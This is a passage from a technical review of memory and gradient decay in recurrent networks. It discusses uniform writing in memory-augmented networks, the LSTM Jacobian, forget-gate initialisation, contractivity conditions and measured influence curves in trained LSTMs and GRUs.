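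A longer copying test shows that the formula omits factors that affect accuracy. With 500 numbers and 50 slots, the DNC reached 24 percent accuracy and uniform writing reached 81 percent. The stretches are about as long as with 50 numbers and 4 slots, so the bound is nearly the same, yet accuracy was 16 points lower, even with a larger controller and five times as many training examples. The difficulty of choosing correctly among 50 slots is a plausible cause.

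Le and colleagues report no measured values of $G$ and no fitted $\lambda$ for any of these networks, so their tests show that the schedule works but support the decay model only indirectly. The model predicts that the advantage of equal stretches depends on the decay rate. In the table of bounds, they beat the uneven stretches in the second row by 25 percent at $\lambda = 0.9$, but by only 3 percent at 0.5 and 5 percent at 0.99. A direct test would measure the contribution profiles of several controllers and check whether uniform writing helps most at intermediate decay rates.

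### When some inputs matter more

Theorem 3 assumes that every input is equally important. Suppose only the first 10 of 50 inputs matter and the rest are blanks, as in the standard copying task with a delay. Uniform writing puts all ten into one slot and fills the other three slots with blanks. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the average contribution of the ten inputs is 0.65. Writing at steps 3, 6, 8 and 10 would raise it to 0.92.

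Le and colleagues proposed cached uniform writing to relax the assumption. The network writes to memory every $L$ steps, where $L$ is at most $T/(D+1)$, and caches the hidden states between writes. At each write it computes an attention weight for every cached state, a learned score of how useful the state is. It updates the controller and the memory with the weighted average of the states, then empties the cache. If $L$ is shorter than the optimal interval, the memory slots fill up before the sequence ends and the network has to learn what to overwrite.

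In the copying tests $L$ was 5, so the cached version wrote ten times to four slots in a sequence of 50. This may be why it did worse than plain uniform writing. All the numbers mattered equally, so using attention to pick out special inputs also gave no advantage.

Two further tasks required some calculation. In the max task, each output is the larger of two neighbouring inputs. In the add task, each output is the average of two inputs, one from each half of the sequence. The LSTM and the NTM failed on both tasks. The DNC versions again had four slots.

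| Accuracy (%) | Add 50 | Add 100 | Max 50 | Max 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing at every step | 83.8 | 22.3 | 59.5 | 27.4 |
| Random writing | 83.0 | 22.7 | 59.7 | 36.5 |
| Uniform writing | 84.8 | 50.9 | 71.7 | 66.2 |
| Cached uniform writing | 94.4 | 60.1 | 82.3 | 70.7 |

The cached version has the best result in every column. Le and colleagues attribute this to its ability to treat inputs differently, by size in the max task and by position in the add task. This explanation fits the max task well, since the smaller number in each pair is irrelevant and plots of the cached network's writes show that it skips some inputs. It fits the add task less well, because nearly every input counts equally towards some sum. There the gain may come from the cache itself, which gives the network several hidden states to use at each write instead of one.

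In another experiment, noise reversed which of the two schedules had the lower error. The networks read 100 points of a sine wave and had to continue it. On clean waves, uniform writing had a mean squared error of 0.44 and the cached version 0.61. With random noise added to the inputs, uniform writing had an error of 0.98 and the cached version 0.55. The ordinary DNC was worse than both, at 1.05 on clean waves and 1.39 on noisy ones.

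On practical tasks the differences were smaller. When the networks classified handwritten digits from their pixels in a scrambled order, the DNC reached 94.0 percent, uniform writing 95.6 and cached uniform writing 96.3. Le and colleagues also classified documents, but they left out the ordinary DNC because it was too slow to train on such large datasets, so those results can't show whether the schedule helped. On the four datasets with results for individual runs, the two uniform schedules differed by less than 0.2 points on average.

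### Has anyone tested the schedule since?

No later study seems to compare uniform writing with other schedules in the same network. Le's thesis adds a link to the code but no new experiment.

The nearest comparison is in *Untangling tradeoffs between recurrence and self-attention in neural networks* (Kerg, Kanuparthi and colleagues, 2020), which tests two networks that attend to their own stored hidden states. Sparse Attentive Backtracking, an earlier design, stores a state every ten steps. The paper's own network keeps the most recent states and a fixed number of older ones that had received the most attention. Both networks learned to copy symbols across a delay of 100 steps and were then tested on longer delays. At 5,000 steps, Sparse Attentive Backtracking got 95 percent right and the paper's network got 99 percent.

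Only the symbols at the start matter in that task, which favours selection. On scrambled digits, where the information is spread out, the two designs scored 94.2 and 94.3 percent. These results fit the equal-importance assumption, but the designs differ in more than their storage rule, and the one that stores at regular intervals uses more memory as the sequence gets longer.

Kerg and colleagues also partly support the idea that a stored state stops fading. They proved that if a network attends equally to all its past states, the gradient of the loss with respect to an early state shrinks no faster than $1/T$. Without attention, it typically shrinks exponentially.

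The best time to store a memory can also depend on the content. In *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories*, Lu, Hasson and colleagues (2022) trained a network with an external memory to predict what would happen next in an environment where past situations sometimes recurred. Its later predictions were better when it stored a memory at the end of an event than in the middle. Storing memories at a fixed interval would coincide with the ends of events only by chance.

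In newer designs, the network often controls when it writes to memory. The review *Memory-Augmented Transformers* (2025) gives the example of Titans, a 2024 model that writes to memory only when its prediction error is large enough to count as a surprise.

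## How do an LSTM's gates push the decay rate toward one?

Le and colleagues asserted that gating brings an LSTM's $\lambda$ closer to 1, but did not derive or measure this. The LSTM's state Jacobian shows that the claim holds for one route from an early input to the final state. Other routes can add to the input's influence through that route or cancel it.

### The Jacobian in four blocks

The recurrent state of an LSTM is the pair $(c_t, h_t)$, so we differentiate both new vectors with respect to both old ones:

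$$J_t = \begin{pmatrix} F_t & M_t \\ E_t F_t & E_t M_t + N_t \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row gives the new cell state and the bottom row the new hidden state. The left column belongs to the old cell state and the right column to the old hidden state. Each letter stands for a $d \times d$ matrix:

$$F_t = \mathrm{diag}(f_t)$$
$$E_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2 c_t)\big)$$
$$M_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(f_t (1-f_t)\, c_{t-1}\big) U_f + \mathrm{diag}\big(i_t (1-i_t)\, z_t\big) U_i + \mathrm{diag}\big(i_t (1 - z_t^2)\big) U_z$$
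$$N_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(o_t (1-o_t) \tanh c_t\big) U_o$$

The update multiplies each entry of $c_{t-1}$ by its forget gate, and the gates depend on $c_{t-1}$ only through $h_{t-1}$, so the cell-to-cell block $F_t$ contains no weight matrix and no slope of an activation function. Peephole connections would add terms to this block. $M_t$ and $N_t$ describe how a change in $h_{t-1}$ alters the gates and the candidate values. $E_t$ is the fraction of a change in the cell that gets through the output gate and the final tanh.

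The one-cell example from the first section had an old cell state of 2.0, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.1, a candidate value of 0.5 and an output gate of 0.5. If all four recurrent weights are 1, its Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.900 & 0.300 \\ 0.042 & 0.252 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Jacobian's eigenvalues are 0.919 and 0.233. If the Jacobian were the same at every step, a small change would eventually shrink by about 8 percent per step, close to the 10 percent that the forget gate alone removes.

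An input can affect a distant hidden state by entering the cell, staying there and coming out at the last step. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* isolates this route by splitting each Jacobian into a diagonal part and a part that mixes units through the recurrent weights. Its contribution is

$$E_T \;\mathrm{diag}\big(f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{i+1}\big)\; \frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x_i}$$

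In a tanh network, every step multiplies the influence by the weight matrix and by that step's tanh slopes. Along an LSTM's cell route, each step in between multiplies the influence only by its forget gates, and the output factor $E_T$ appears once, however long the lag.

### A product of forget gates

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the usual account of the LSTM, in which the gradient passes almost unweakened when the forget gates are near one. How near they have to be depends on the lag. With a constant gate $f$, the path through the cell state keeps a fraction $f^{k}$ of an input's influence after $k$ steps. If only the bias $b_f$ contributes to the gate, then $f = \sigma(b_f)$ and $1/(1-f) = 1 + e^{b_f}$.

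| Forget bias $b_f$ | Gate $f$ | $1/(1-f)$, in steps | Influence left after 100 steps | Slope $f(1-f)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 3.7 | $2.5 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 8.4 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.11 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.0099 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.0010 |

A forget gate of 0.731 keeps most of the cell state at each step but almost none of it after 100 steps. Small changes to the gate near 1 therefore affect long-term retention far more than large changes near 0.5.

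An LSTM's gates vary from step to step, so their average can be a misleading measure of how much influence survives. Suppose a gate is 0.999 at 99 steps and 0.01 at one step. Its average is 0.989, and a constant gate of that size would keep 33 percent of the influence. The product of the actual values is 0.9 percent, because the one nearly closed gate erases almost everything stored before it. This variation is useful because the network can hold a value for a long time and then discard it in response to an input, but it also makes the decay depend on the input sequence.

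### From a fixed weight of 1 to a learned gate

In the 1997 design, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wanted the error signal in a single unit connected to itself neither to grow nor to shrink. This requires the slope of the activation function times the weight to equal 1 at every step, whatever the unit's value, so the unit must be linear and the weight must be 1. They called this part of the cell the constant error carrousel. In the notation above, $F_t$ is the identity matrix at every step, so the product of the $F_t$ is also the identity.

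However, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proved constant error flow only for their truncated gradient, which ignores the blocks $M_t$ and $N_t$. The true derivative still includes them, so even the 1997 network does not have a perfectly flat contribution profile.

*Learning to forget* added the forget gate, which replaced the cell's fixed weight of 1 with a learned number between 0 and 1. This allowed gradients through the cell to vanish again. A newly initialised network with zero biases and small weights has forget gates around 0.5, so its cell loses about half of its contents at each step when training begins.

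The usual remedy is to start with a positive forget bias, typically 1 or 2. In a search of over ten thousand recurrent architectures, *An empirical exploration of recurrent network architectures* found that a bias of 1 closed the performance gap between the LSTM and a simpler gated network, the GRU. However, a bias of 1 gives an initial memory of about four steps, as the table shows.

### Choosing the bias from the expected time span

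In *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, Tallec and Ollivier (2018) derived the gates from the requirement that a network that handles a sequence well should also handle it slowed down, for example with blanks between the symbols. An ordinary tanh network fails this requirement, since adding a few blanks can turn an easy task into one it can't learn.

They started from a continuous-time version of the network. Slowing the input by a constant factor $\alpha$ multiplies the state's rate of change by $\alpha$. Converted back to discrete steps, the update becomes

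$$h_t = (1-\alpha)\, h_{t-1} + \alpha \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)$$

This unit keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its old value at each step, so it forgets over roughly $1/\alpha$ steps. If the speed of the input varies, $\alpha$ has to vary too, and the network must compute it from the data. The computed $\alpha$ then acts as the input gate and $1-\alpha$ as the forget gate. Giving each unit its own gates lets different units work on different time scales.

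Tallec and Ollivier tested this on networks of 64 units that had to recall the previous character of a sequence in which each character was repeated. If every character was repeated the same number of times, units with a fixed learned $\alpha$ solved the task. Only the gated network also solved it when the number of repeats varied.

The derivation also suggests how to set the biases. If the longest dependency in the data spans about $T_{\max}$ steps, then

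$$b_f \sim \log\big(\mathcal{U}(1,\, T_{\max}-1)\big), \qquad b_i = -b_f$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ means a uniform random draw for each unit. Since the forgetting time is $1 + e^{b_f}$, this "chrono initialisation" spreads the forgetting times evenly between 2 and $T_{\max}$ steps. The second formula makes the input gate start at $1 - f$.

The paired input gate also keeps the cell state in a range where the hidden state responds to it. If a cell with $f = 0.99$ and an input gate of 0.5 keeps receiving a candidate value of 1, its state climbs towards 50, where the final tanh is nearly flat and changes in the cell barely affect the hidden state. With an input gate of 0.01, the cell state is a weighted average of past candidates, so it stays between −1 and 1, where the slope of tanh is at least 0.42.

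With 128 hidden units, chrono initialisation clearly beat a forget bias of 1 on the copying task at delays of 500 and 2,000 steps. On the adding task with 750 steps, it learned seven times faster. The standard network did learn that task eventually, although a constant gate of 0.731 would keep about $10^{-102}$ of an input's influence over 750 steps. Training can evidently find its way out of a poor starting point, presumably by raising the gates. The gains were small on real data:

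| Task | Forget bias 1 | Chrono initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Digits read pixel by pixel in scrambled order, accuracy | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| Next character in Wikipedia text, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.38 | 1.37 |

Tallec and Ollivier suggest that short dependencies dominate in character prediction. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) applied their initialisation to a simplified LSTM with only a forget gate.

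### Gates that are hard to move

A forget gate never reaches exactly 1. Miller and Hardt prove that if the weights and inputs are bounded, there is a fixed number below 1 that no forget gate in the network exceeds. The forgetting time can still be long, because it grows exponentially with the number fed into the gate. A value of 5 gives about 150 steps, and a value of 10 gives about 22,000. In single-precision arithmetic, the computed gate rounds to exactly 1 once that number passes about 17.

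A more practical difficulty is that gates are hard to train near 1, where long memory needs them to be. The gradient that trains a gate contains the slope of the logistic function, $f(1-f)$, listed in the last column of the first table, which shrinks toward zero as the gate approaches 0 or 1. Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2020) argue in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* that learning effectively stops once a gate gets close enough to either value.

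This argument is strongest when the gate has to change at one particular step, for example to erase a cell when a certain symbol arrives, and weaker for a bias that acts at every step. The derivative of $f^k$ with respect to the bias is $k f^k (1-f)$, because the bias affects all $k$ gates in the product. For a lag of 100 steps, this is 0.37 at $f = 0.99$ and $4 \times 10^{-29}$ at $f = 0.5$. A network that starts with gates near 0.5 therefore gets almost no training signal about a 100-step dependency through the cell route, while one that starts at 0.99 gets a strong signal. Saturation still reduces the signal if the gate is much closer to 1 than the lag requires.

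Gu and colleagues added a second gate, $r$, which moves the first one up or down:

$$g = r\,\big(1 - (1-f)^2\big) + (1-r)\, f^2$$

The cell then uses $g$ in place of $f$. When $f = 0.9$, $g$ can lie anywhere between 0.81 and 0.99. At the upper end, $1 - g = (1-f)^2$, so the forgetting time is squared, from 10 steps to 100. The first gate can therefore stay at 0.9, where its slope is still 0.09.

They also drew the initial forget gates uniformly between 0 and 1, so the chance that a unit's forgetting time exceeds $T$ steps is $1/T$. A network of 200 units therefore starts with about two that remember for over 100 steps. Chrono initialisation with $T_{\max} = 1{,}000$ would give 90 percent of the units a memory that long, but it requires choosing $T_{\max}$, and Gu and colleagues found its results sensitive to that choice. With both changes, the LSTM solved memory tasks that were extremely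 difficult for the standard version.

### The GRU

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has no separate cell state. Writing $a_t$ for its update gate and $r_t$ for its reset gate, its update is

$$h_t = (1 - a_t) \odot h_{t-1} + a_t \odot \tanh\big(U (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + W x_t + b\big)$$

The GRU's Jacobian $\partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$ is $\mathrm{diag}(1 - a_t)$ plus terms that contain recurrent weights, so $1 - a_t$ acts as the forget gate. The same gate controls both keeping and writing, so a unit that keeps 99 percent of its old value can take in only 1 percent of the new one. The GRU also has no output gate, so the hidden state contains everything the unit stores, and this Jacobian captures the whole recurrence.

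*M$^2$RNN* (2026), a recurrent language model, adds a forget gate to counter vanishing gradients, but computes it from the current input alone. The gate doesn't depend on the previous state, so the term with $U_f$ drops out of the Jacobian. Each of the model's heads, its parallel recurrent units, uses a single gate value because separate values for different parts of a head brought only marginal improvements.

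### The ratio bound for the LSTM

Le and colleagues needed a ratio bound for the LSTM to place it within their theory. Their derivation has four gaps.

1. They write $\partial h_j / \partial h_{j-1}$ as a sum of four terms, one for each recurrent weight matrix. This is only the bottom-right block of the Jacobian, $E_j M_j + N_j$, so chaining it from step to step leaves out the forget gates' product.
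2. They rewrite this block, multiplied by $\partial h_{j-1}/\partial x_{j-1}$, as a matrix times $\partial h_j/\partial x_j$ plus a remainder. The matrix first stands on the left of $\partial h_j/\partial x_j$ and then, in the next step, on the right. The bound needs it on the right, but the product changes when the order does, and a $d \times d$ matrix fits there only if the input has as many numbers as the state.
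3. They discard the remainder at long lags by saying that the LSTM is contractive, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor at each step. They cite Miller and Hardt, who proved this only under restrictive conditions.
4. Even in a contractive network, a remainder that shrinks to zero isn't enough. $G(i,T)$ shrinks too, and the ratio stays bounded only if the remainder shrinks at least as fast.

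The first gap leaves out the mechanism that the LSTM was built around. In the one-cell example, the hidden-to-hidden entry is 0.252, which gives $10^{-6}$ when chained over ten steps, while the full Jacobian's larger eigenvalue gives 0.43. In an extreme case, an LSTM's recurrent weights are all zero and its forget gate is 0.99. The hidden-to-hidden product is then zero at every lag above zero, although 37 percent of an input's influence remains in the cell after 100 steps.

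The claim about $\lambda$ is right when there are no recurrent weights, the gates are constant and the slopes are equal at every step. One cell's profile is then exactly geometric with $\lambda = f$, so pushing the forget gate $f$ towards 1 also pushes $\lambda$ towards 1.

The input gate can push $\lambda$ past 1. Suppose a cell reads ten inputs, its gates follow a separate control signal, and its forget gate stays at 0.99. The input gate is 0.5 for the first nine inputs and 0.05 for the last, which is irrelevant. The last input then contributes about a tenth as much as each of the others, and solving for $\lambda$ gives 1.44. This value reflects the input gate suppressing an irrelevant input, and, as with the saturated tanh network earlier, the gradients aren't exploding.

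### When is an LSTM contractive?

A single cell is enough to show that LSTMs are not contractive in general. Set all biases and inputs to zero and all recurrent weights to zero except $U_z = 3$. At the zero state every gate is 0.5, the hidden state is half the cell state, and a small change in the cell becomes

$$0.5\, c + 0.5 \times 3 \times 0.5\, c = 1.25\, c$$

The change grows by 25 percent per step until the tanh functions limit it.

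Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026), in *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, found the corresponding threshold for large networks with random weights. They drew each recurrent weight with variance $g^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of units and $g$ the gain. With zero biases, the eigenvalues of the cell update's Jacobian at the zero state fill a disc of radius $g/4$ centred on the forget gate's value, 0.5. The disc reaches 1 at $g = 2$. In simulations of both the LSTM and the GRU, small changes began to grow at almost exactly that gain.

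When all units share the same biases, the formula for the critical gain reduces to $(1-f)/(i\,o)$, where $f$, $i$ and $o$ are the forget, input and output gates at the zero state. Raising only the forget bias to 1 lowers the critical gain from 2 to about 1.1, because it moves the centre of the disc towards 1 without shrinking it. If the input gate starts at $1-f$, as in chrono initialisation, the critical gain is $1/o$, which is 2 for any forgetting time.

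Miller and Hardt's conditions guarantee contraction for every input and every pair of reachable states. Let $\bar f$ be the largest value that any forget gate can take. The largest row sum of absolute weights must be below $1 - \bar f$ for $U_i$ and $U_o$, at most $(1 - \bar f)/4$ for $U_z$, and below $(1-\bar f)^2$ for $U_f$.

| Largest forget gate | Limit for $U_i$ and $U_o$ | Limit for $U_z$ | Limit for $U_f$ |
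|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |

Each limit applies to a whole row, so with 200 units the individual weights must be far smaller than the limit. Under these limits, the units have almost no influence on one another as the forget gates approach 1. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Miller and Hardt left finding others as an open problem. Their proof uses the infinity norm. In the Euclidean norm, they guarantee contraction only over a block of several steps, and the block's length grows with the logarithm of the number of units.

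A contractive network can't hold information indefinitely. Miller and Hardt prove that it behaves almost like a network that reads only a fixed number of recent inputs. If every step shrinks differences to 0.9 of their size and each input can move the state by at most 1, the last 66 inputs determine the state to within 0.01. With a factor of 0.99, this takes the last 917 inputs.

To find out how much this restriction hurts performance, they trained ordinary networks and then retrained them with the weights forced to satisfy the conditions after every update. Word prediction was measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

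| Task and measure | LSTM, free | LSTM, stable | Tanh network, free | Tanh network, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Labelling words in travel queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 95.1 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Next word on Wikitext-2, perplexity (lower is better) | 95.7 | 113.2 | 146.7 | 143.5 |
| Next character on Penn Treebank, bits (lower is better) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

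The stable LSTM matched the unconstrained one on music and nearly matched it on the travel queries. It did clearly worse on both language tasks, although it still beat the tanh networks on the word-level one. The gap can't be attributed to long memory alone, because the stability conditions also shrink the weights that let units interact, and Miller and Hardt reused the settings they had tuned for the unconstrained networks.

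They also tested how stable the unconstrained LSTMs were in practice, using only sequences from the data and searching by gradient ascent for the pair of states that stayed furthest apart. Over blocks of about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words, the networks brought every such pair closer together. So these LSTMs also forgot, though the gradient of their loss with respect to earlier inputs faded more slowly than in the tanh networks.

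### The routes outside the cell

Le and colleagues left out the cell route, but the forget gates alone don't determine the decay either. For example, in the one-cell network above, with its input and output gates at 0.5, the factor per step near the zero state is $f + 0.25\, U_z$.

| Forget gate | $U_z$ | Factor per step | Forget gates alone, 20 steps | Actual influence, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
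| 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | $10^{-6}$ | 87 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | −2 | 0.49 | 0.82 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ |

In the first row, an input's influence grows even though the forget gate halves the cell at every step. In the last row, the gate keeps 99 percent of the cell, but feedback through the hidden state cancels about half of the stored value at each step. A forget gate near 1 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a $\lambda$ near 1.

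*h-detach* (Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) analyzes LSTM training by splitting each step's Jacobian into a column for the old cell state, $A_t$, and a column for the old hidden state, $B_t$. Multiplying out the factors $(A_t + B_t)$ over ten steps gives 1,024 products, only one of which stays in the cell column throughout. The others contain recurrent weights, often many times over, so when those weights are large, these products can outweigh the cell's contribution to the gradient.

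Their remedy, h-detach, randomly blocks the backward signal through the old hidden state at some steps and leaves the forward pass unchanged. On average, this multiplies $B_t$ by the probability $p$ of letting the signal through. On the copying task with a delay of 300 steps, the ordinary LSTM reached about 82 percent accuracy in its best run and much less in many others. With h-detach it reached about 100 percent and depended less on the random starting weights. Among networks trained at a delay of 100 steps, those trained with h-detach were also more accurate at longer delays. At 1,000 steps, the ordinary LSTM was 29 percent accurate, and the one trained with a quarter of the signals blocked was 63 percent accurate.

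Blocking the cell route instead made training much worse. On the copying task with a delay of 100, an ordinary LSTM usually converged in about 150 passes through the data, but the altered version had not converged after 500. On handwritten digits read pixel by pixel, no run exceeded 60 percent accuracy, compared with 98.5 percent for ordinary training. This is good evidence that the cell route carries the learning signal for long dependencies. However, Kanuparthi and colleagues saw no benefit from h-detach in language modelling.

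The derivative behind the input contribution $G$ includes the products that contain recurrent weights, since changes in an input also travel along those routes. A large $G$ at a long lag therefore doesn't show that the cell stored the input. Comparing $G$ with the product of the forget gates at the same steps can show how much of the influence passes through the cell.

### Output gates and separate rates

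The cell route ends in the factor $E_T$, which depends on the output gate at the final step. Suppose a cell holds the value 1 and its output gate is 0.01 at one step and 0.9 at the next. The share of a small change in the cell that reaches the hidden state rises from 0.4 percent to 38 percent. An early input's contribution to $h$ then grows about 90-fold in one step, even though the cell loses a little of its stored value between the two steps.

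For a single cell and a fixed final step, $E_T$ scales the cell route's contribution from every earlier input by the same amount, so it doesn't change the decay rate. With several cells, it affects which cells' decay rates show up in the measurement. Suppose one cell has a forget gate of 0.9 and another has 0.999. After 50 steps, the first keeps 0.5 percent of an input's influence and the second keeps 95 percent. If the second cell's output gate is closed at step $T$, the profile measured from $h_T$ falls by about 10 percent per step, and $\lambda$ comes out near 0.9. If the gate opens at the next step, the same network appears to stay sensitive for hundreds of steps. Measuring from the cell state $c_T$ avoids this jump, but one $\lambda$ still has to describe two different decay rates.

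*Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) reviews analyses of the LSTM's time scale under fairly general conditions, all of which find that the forget gate is the main factor. That supports the reasoning behind Le and colleagues' claim, but a network of 200 cells has 200 forget gates, each with its own sequence of values over time.

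## What do measured influence curves look like in trained networks?

Most published curves show a quantity closely related to $G$, such as a derivative averaged over a text or a product of gates. Helfrich and Ye plotted $G$ itself for a network with two blocks of hidden units. The long-term block has 24 units and an orthogonal recurrent matrix. The short-term block has 16 units and a matrix whose eigenvalues all stay below 1 in absolute value. They made a heat map for each block after five epochs of training on a 50-step adding task.

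Influence faded quickly with lag in the short-term block but could stay large until the end of the sequence in the long-term block. A few inputs appeared as vertical stripes because they influenced all later states more strongly than neighbouring inputs did. These stripes may not correspond to the two marked numbers in the adding task, because the maps come from a mini-batch and the markers fall at different steps in different sequences.

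A single curve for all 40 units would blend the long-term and short-term blocks, and the task needs both. On sequences of 750 steps, a network without the long-term block never approached zero error. A network without the short-term block took almost six passes through the data to beat a constant answer, if it did so at all.

### How long a language model stays sensitive to a word

Verwimp and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM with 256 cells, trained to predict the next word in Penn Treebank, about 900,000 words of newspaper text. The singular values of the averaged derivatives of the cell state fell sharply over about the first five words, but some sensitivity remained beyond 20.

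In *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models*, a longer study from 2020, Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq followed the influence for up to 50 words. They also rescaled the embedding space so that every direction had the same variance, which removes one of the arbitrary scales described earlier. The largest singular value again fell fast, but not exponentially. In the same LSTM with random weights, it fell exponentially and much faster, so the bend in the curve results from training.

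In a plain recurrent network of the same size, the largest singular value dropped below $10^{-10}$ after 20 words. This network hardly learned the task, with a test perplexity of 648 against 104 for the LSTM, so its short memory may partly result from failed training. The GRU's curve lay between those of the LSTM's cell state and hidden state.

Influence did not always decay more slowly in better models. Verwimp and colleagues trained LSTMs with 512 cells on two collections of Wikipedia articles, one of 2 million words and one of 100 million, with the same vocabulary and test set. The model trained on the larger collection had a test perplexity of 42, compared with 112 for the other, but the influence of a word faded faster in it than in the model trained on the smaller one.

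They also fitted an exponential curve, $a\,e^{-b\tau}$, to the influence of individual words at a lag of $\tau$ words. For "the", $b$ was 0.66, so its influence fell by nearly half with each new word. For "congressional", $b$ was 0.11, a loss of about 10 percent per word. After ten words, "the" keeps 0.1 percent of its initial influence and "congressional" keeps 33 percent. Rare words generally had a larger and longer-lasting influence. Of the words occurring fewer than ten times in the training text, 76 percent had a $b$ of 0.2 or less.

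Influence can also rise again at longer lags. Verwimp and colleagues trained a 50-unit LSTM on an artificial stream of ten symbols. Each cycle starts with a new random symbol, followed by 15 copies of the symbol that opened the previous cycle. For example, the stream might run A, fifteen Bs, C, fifteen As, D, fifteen Cs. To predict the first of the fifteen As, the network must remember the A it read 16 steps earlier. The trained network made only 15 avoidable mistakes in about 161,000 predictions.

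The cell state's sensitivity to a new symbol first fell, then rose as the time to use the symbol approached. Little sensitivity remained after 32 steps, when the symbol was no longer needed. A decay rate fitted to the first ten steps would not have shown the rise.

### Why the average curve bends

If half of a network's units keep 0.9 of an input's influence at each step and the other half keep 0.999, each group's influence curve is exactly geometric, but the average of the two curves is not.

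| Lag | Units at 0.9 | Units at 0.999 | Average | Factor for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.990 | 0.669 | 0.973 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.951 | 0.478 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.905 | 0.452 | 0.999 |

The last column is the ratio of the average at lag $k+1$ to the average at lag $k$:

$$\frac{0.9^{k+1} + 0.999^{k+1}}{0.9^{k} + 0.999^{k}}$$

This ratio is an average of the two rates, weighted by how much influence each group still has. At lag 0 the two groups have equal weight. By lag 50 the fast group has almost no influence left, so the ratio is close to 0.999. Someone who measured only the first ten steps would estimate a loss of about 4 percent per step and predict an average of 0.018 at lag 100, when the true value is 25 times larger.

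The same argument works for any number of rates, as long as the contributions don't cancel. The factor per step can then only rise with lag, towards that of the slowest units. The curve itself still can't turn upward, so the renewed rise in the artificial stream must have another cause, such as gates that respond to the position in the cycle or feedback between units.

The power law $1/(k+1)$ from the earlier discussion of mixed rates arises when the units' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

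$$\int_0^1 \lambda^k \, d\lambda = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

This may also explain why influence decayed exponentially in the random LSTM. Its starting weights were all between −0.05 and 0.05, so its forget gates were nearly equal and its cells decayed at almost the same rate. Training made the gates differ between cells, and the influence of different words then decayed at different rates.

### Five gated networks on one task

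The most detailed recent measurements come from Livi's *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (December 2025, revised August 2026). He trained five kinds of gated network with 256 hidden units each. Two were the LSTM and the GRU, and the other three used the leaky update from the previous section, in which each unit keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its old value at every step. The first of these three kept $\alpha$ at a fixed number, the second set it with one learned gate shared by all units, and the third gave each unit its own learned gate.

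Each sequence had 1,536 steps of random 16-dimensional inputs. To compute the target, Livi applied the same fixed projection to the inputs at six earlier steps, between 64 and 768 steps back, then took a weighted sum and added noise. Livi trained every network with five random seeds, froze the weights and measured decay on 12,000 new sequences, at 192 lags from 4 to 768 steps.

He measured a quantity he calls the envelope, which differs from $G$. For each unit, he used the gates and a first-order correction for the recurrent weights to estimate how much of a small change in that unit survives in the same unit after a given lag. He multiplied this by the step size that the training algorithm AdamW effectively applies to that unit, took absolute values and summed over all units. The envelope leaves out the input factor $B_i$ and most of the influence that passes from one unit to another. He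 compared it with the diagonal of the full Jacobian product and found that the two gave almost the same ranking of lags. That check doesn't cover the off-diagonal entries, which $G$ includes.

With a fixed gate $\alpha$, a slow unit's memory depends on $1-\alpha$, because the route on which each unit keeps its own value has a weight of $(1-\alpha)^k$ over $k$ steps. The route that passes through the recurrent matrix at every step has a weight of roughly $\alpha^k$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 20 steps, the first weight is 0.36 and the second is about $10^{-26}$. In *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Livi (2025) factored $\alpha$ out of every Jacobian and concluded that gradients decay roughly as $\alpha^k$, which could mislead readers because it describes only the second route.

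The table gives the fits from the 2026 version. The exponential rate is how much the natural logarithm falls per step, and $r^2$ is 1 for a perfect fit.

| Network | Exponential rate | $r^2$ | Power-law exponent | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed gate | 0.050 | 1.00 | not given | 0.85 |
| One shared gate | 0.071 | 1.00 | not given | 0.85 |
| One gate per unit | 0.006 | 0.93 | 1.51 | 0.98 |
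| GRU | 0.004 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | 0.004 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.89 |

At a rate of 0.050, the envelope keeps 95 percent of its value per step, which gives a time constant of 20 steps. The shared gate's time constant is 14 steps. At the LSTM's rate of 0.004, the envelope keeps about 99.6 percent per step, which gives a time constant of 250 steps. Livi considers a power law with a gradual cutoff near lag 300 the best description of the LSTM, because the same form, with different settings, also fits the other networks.

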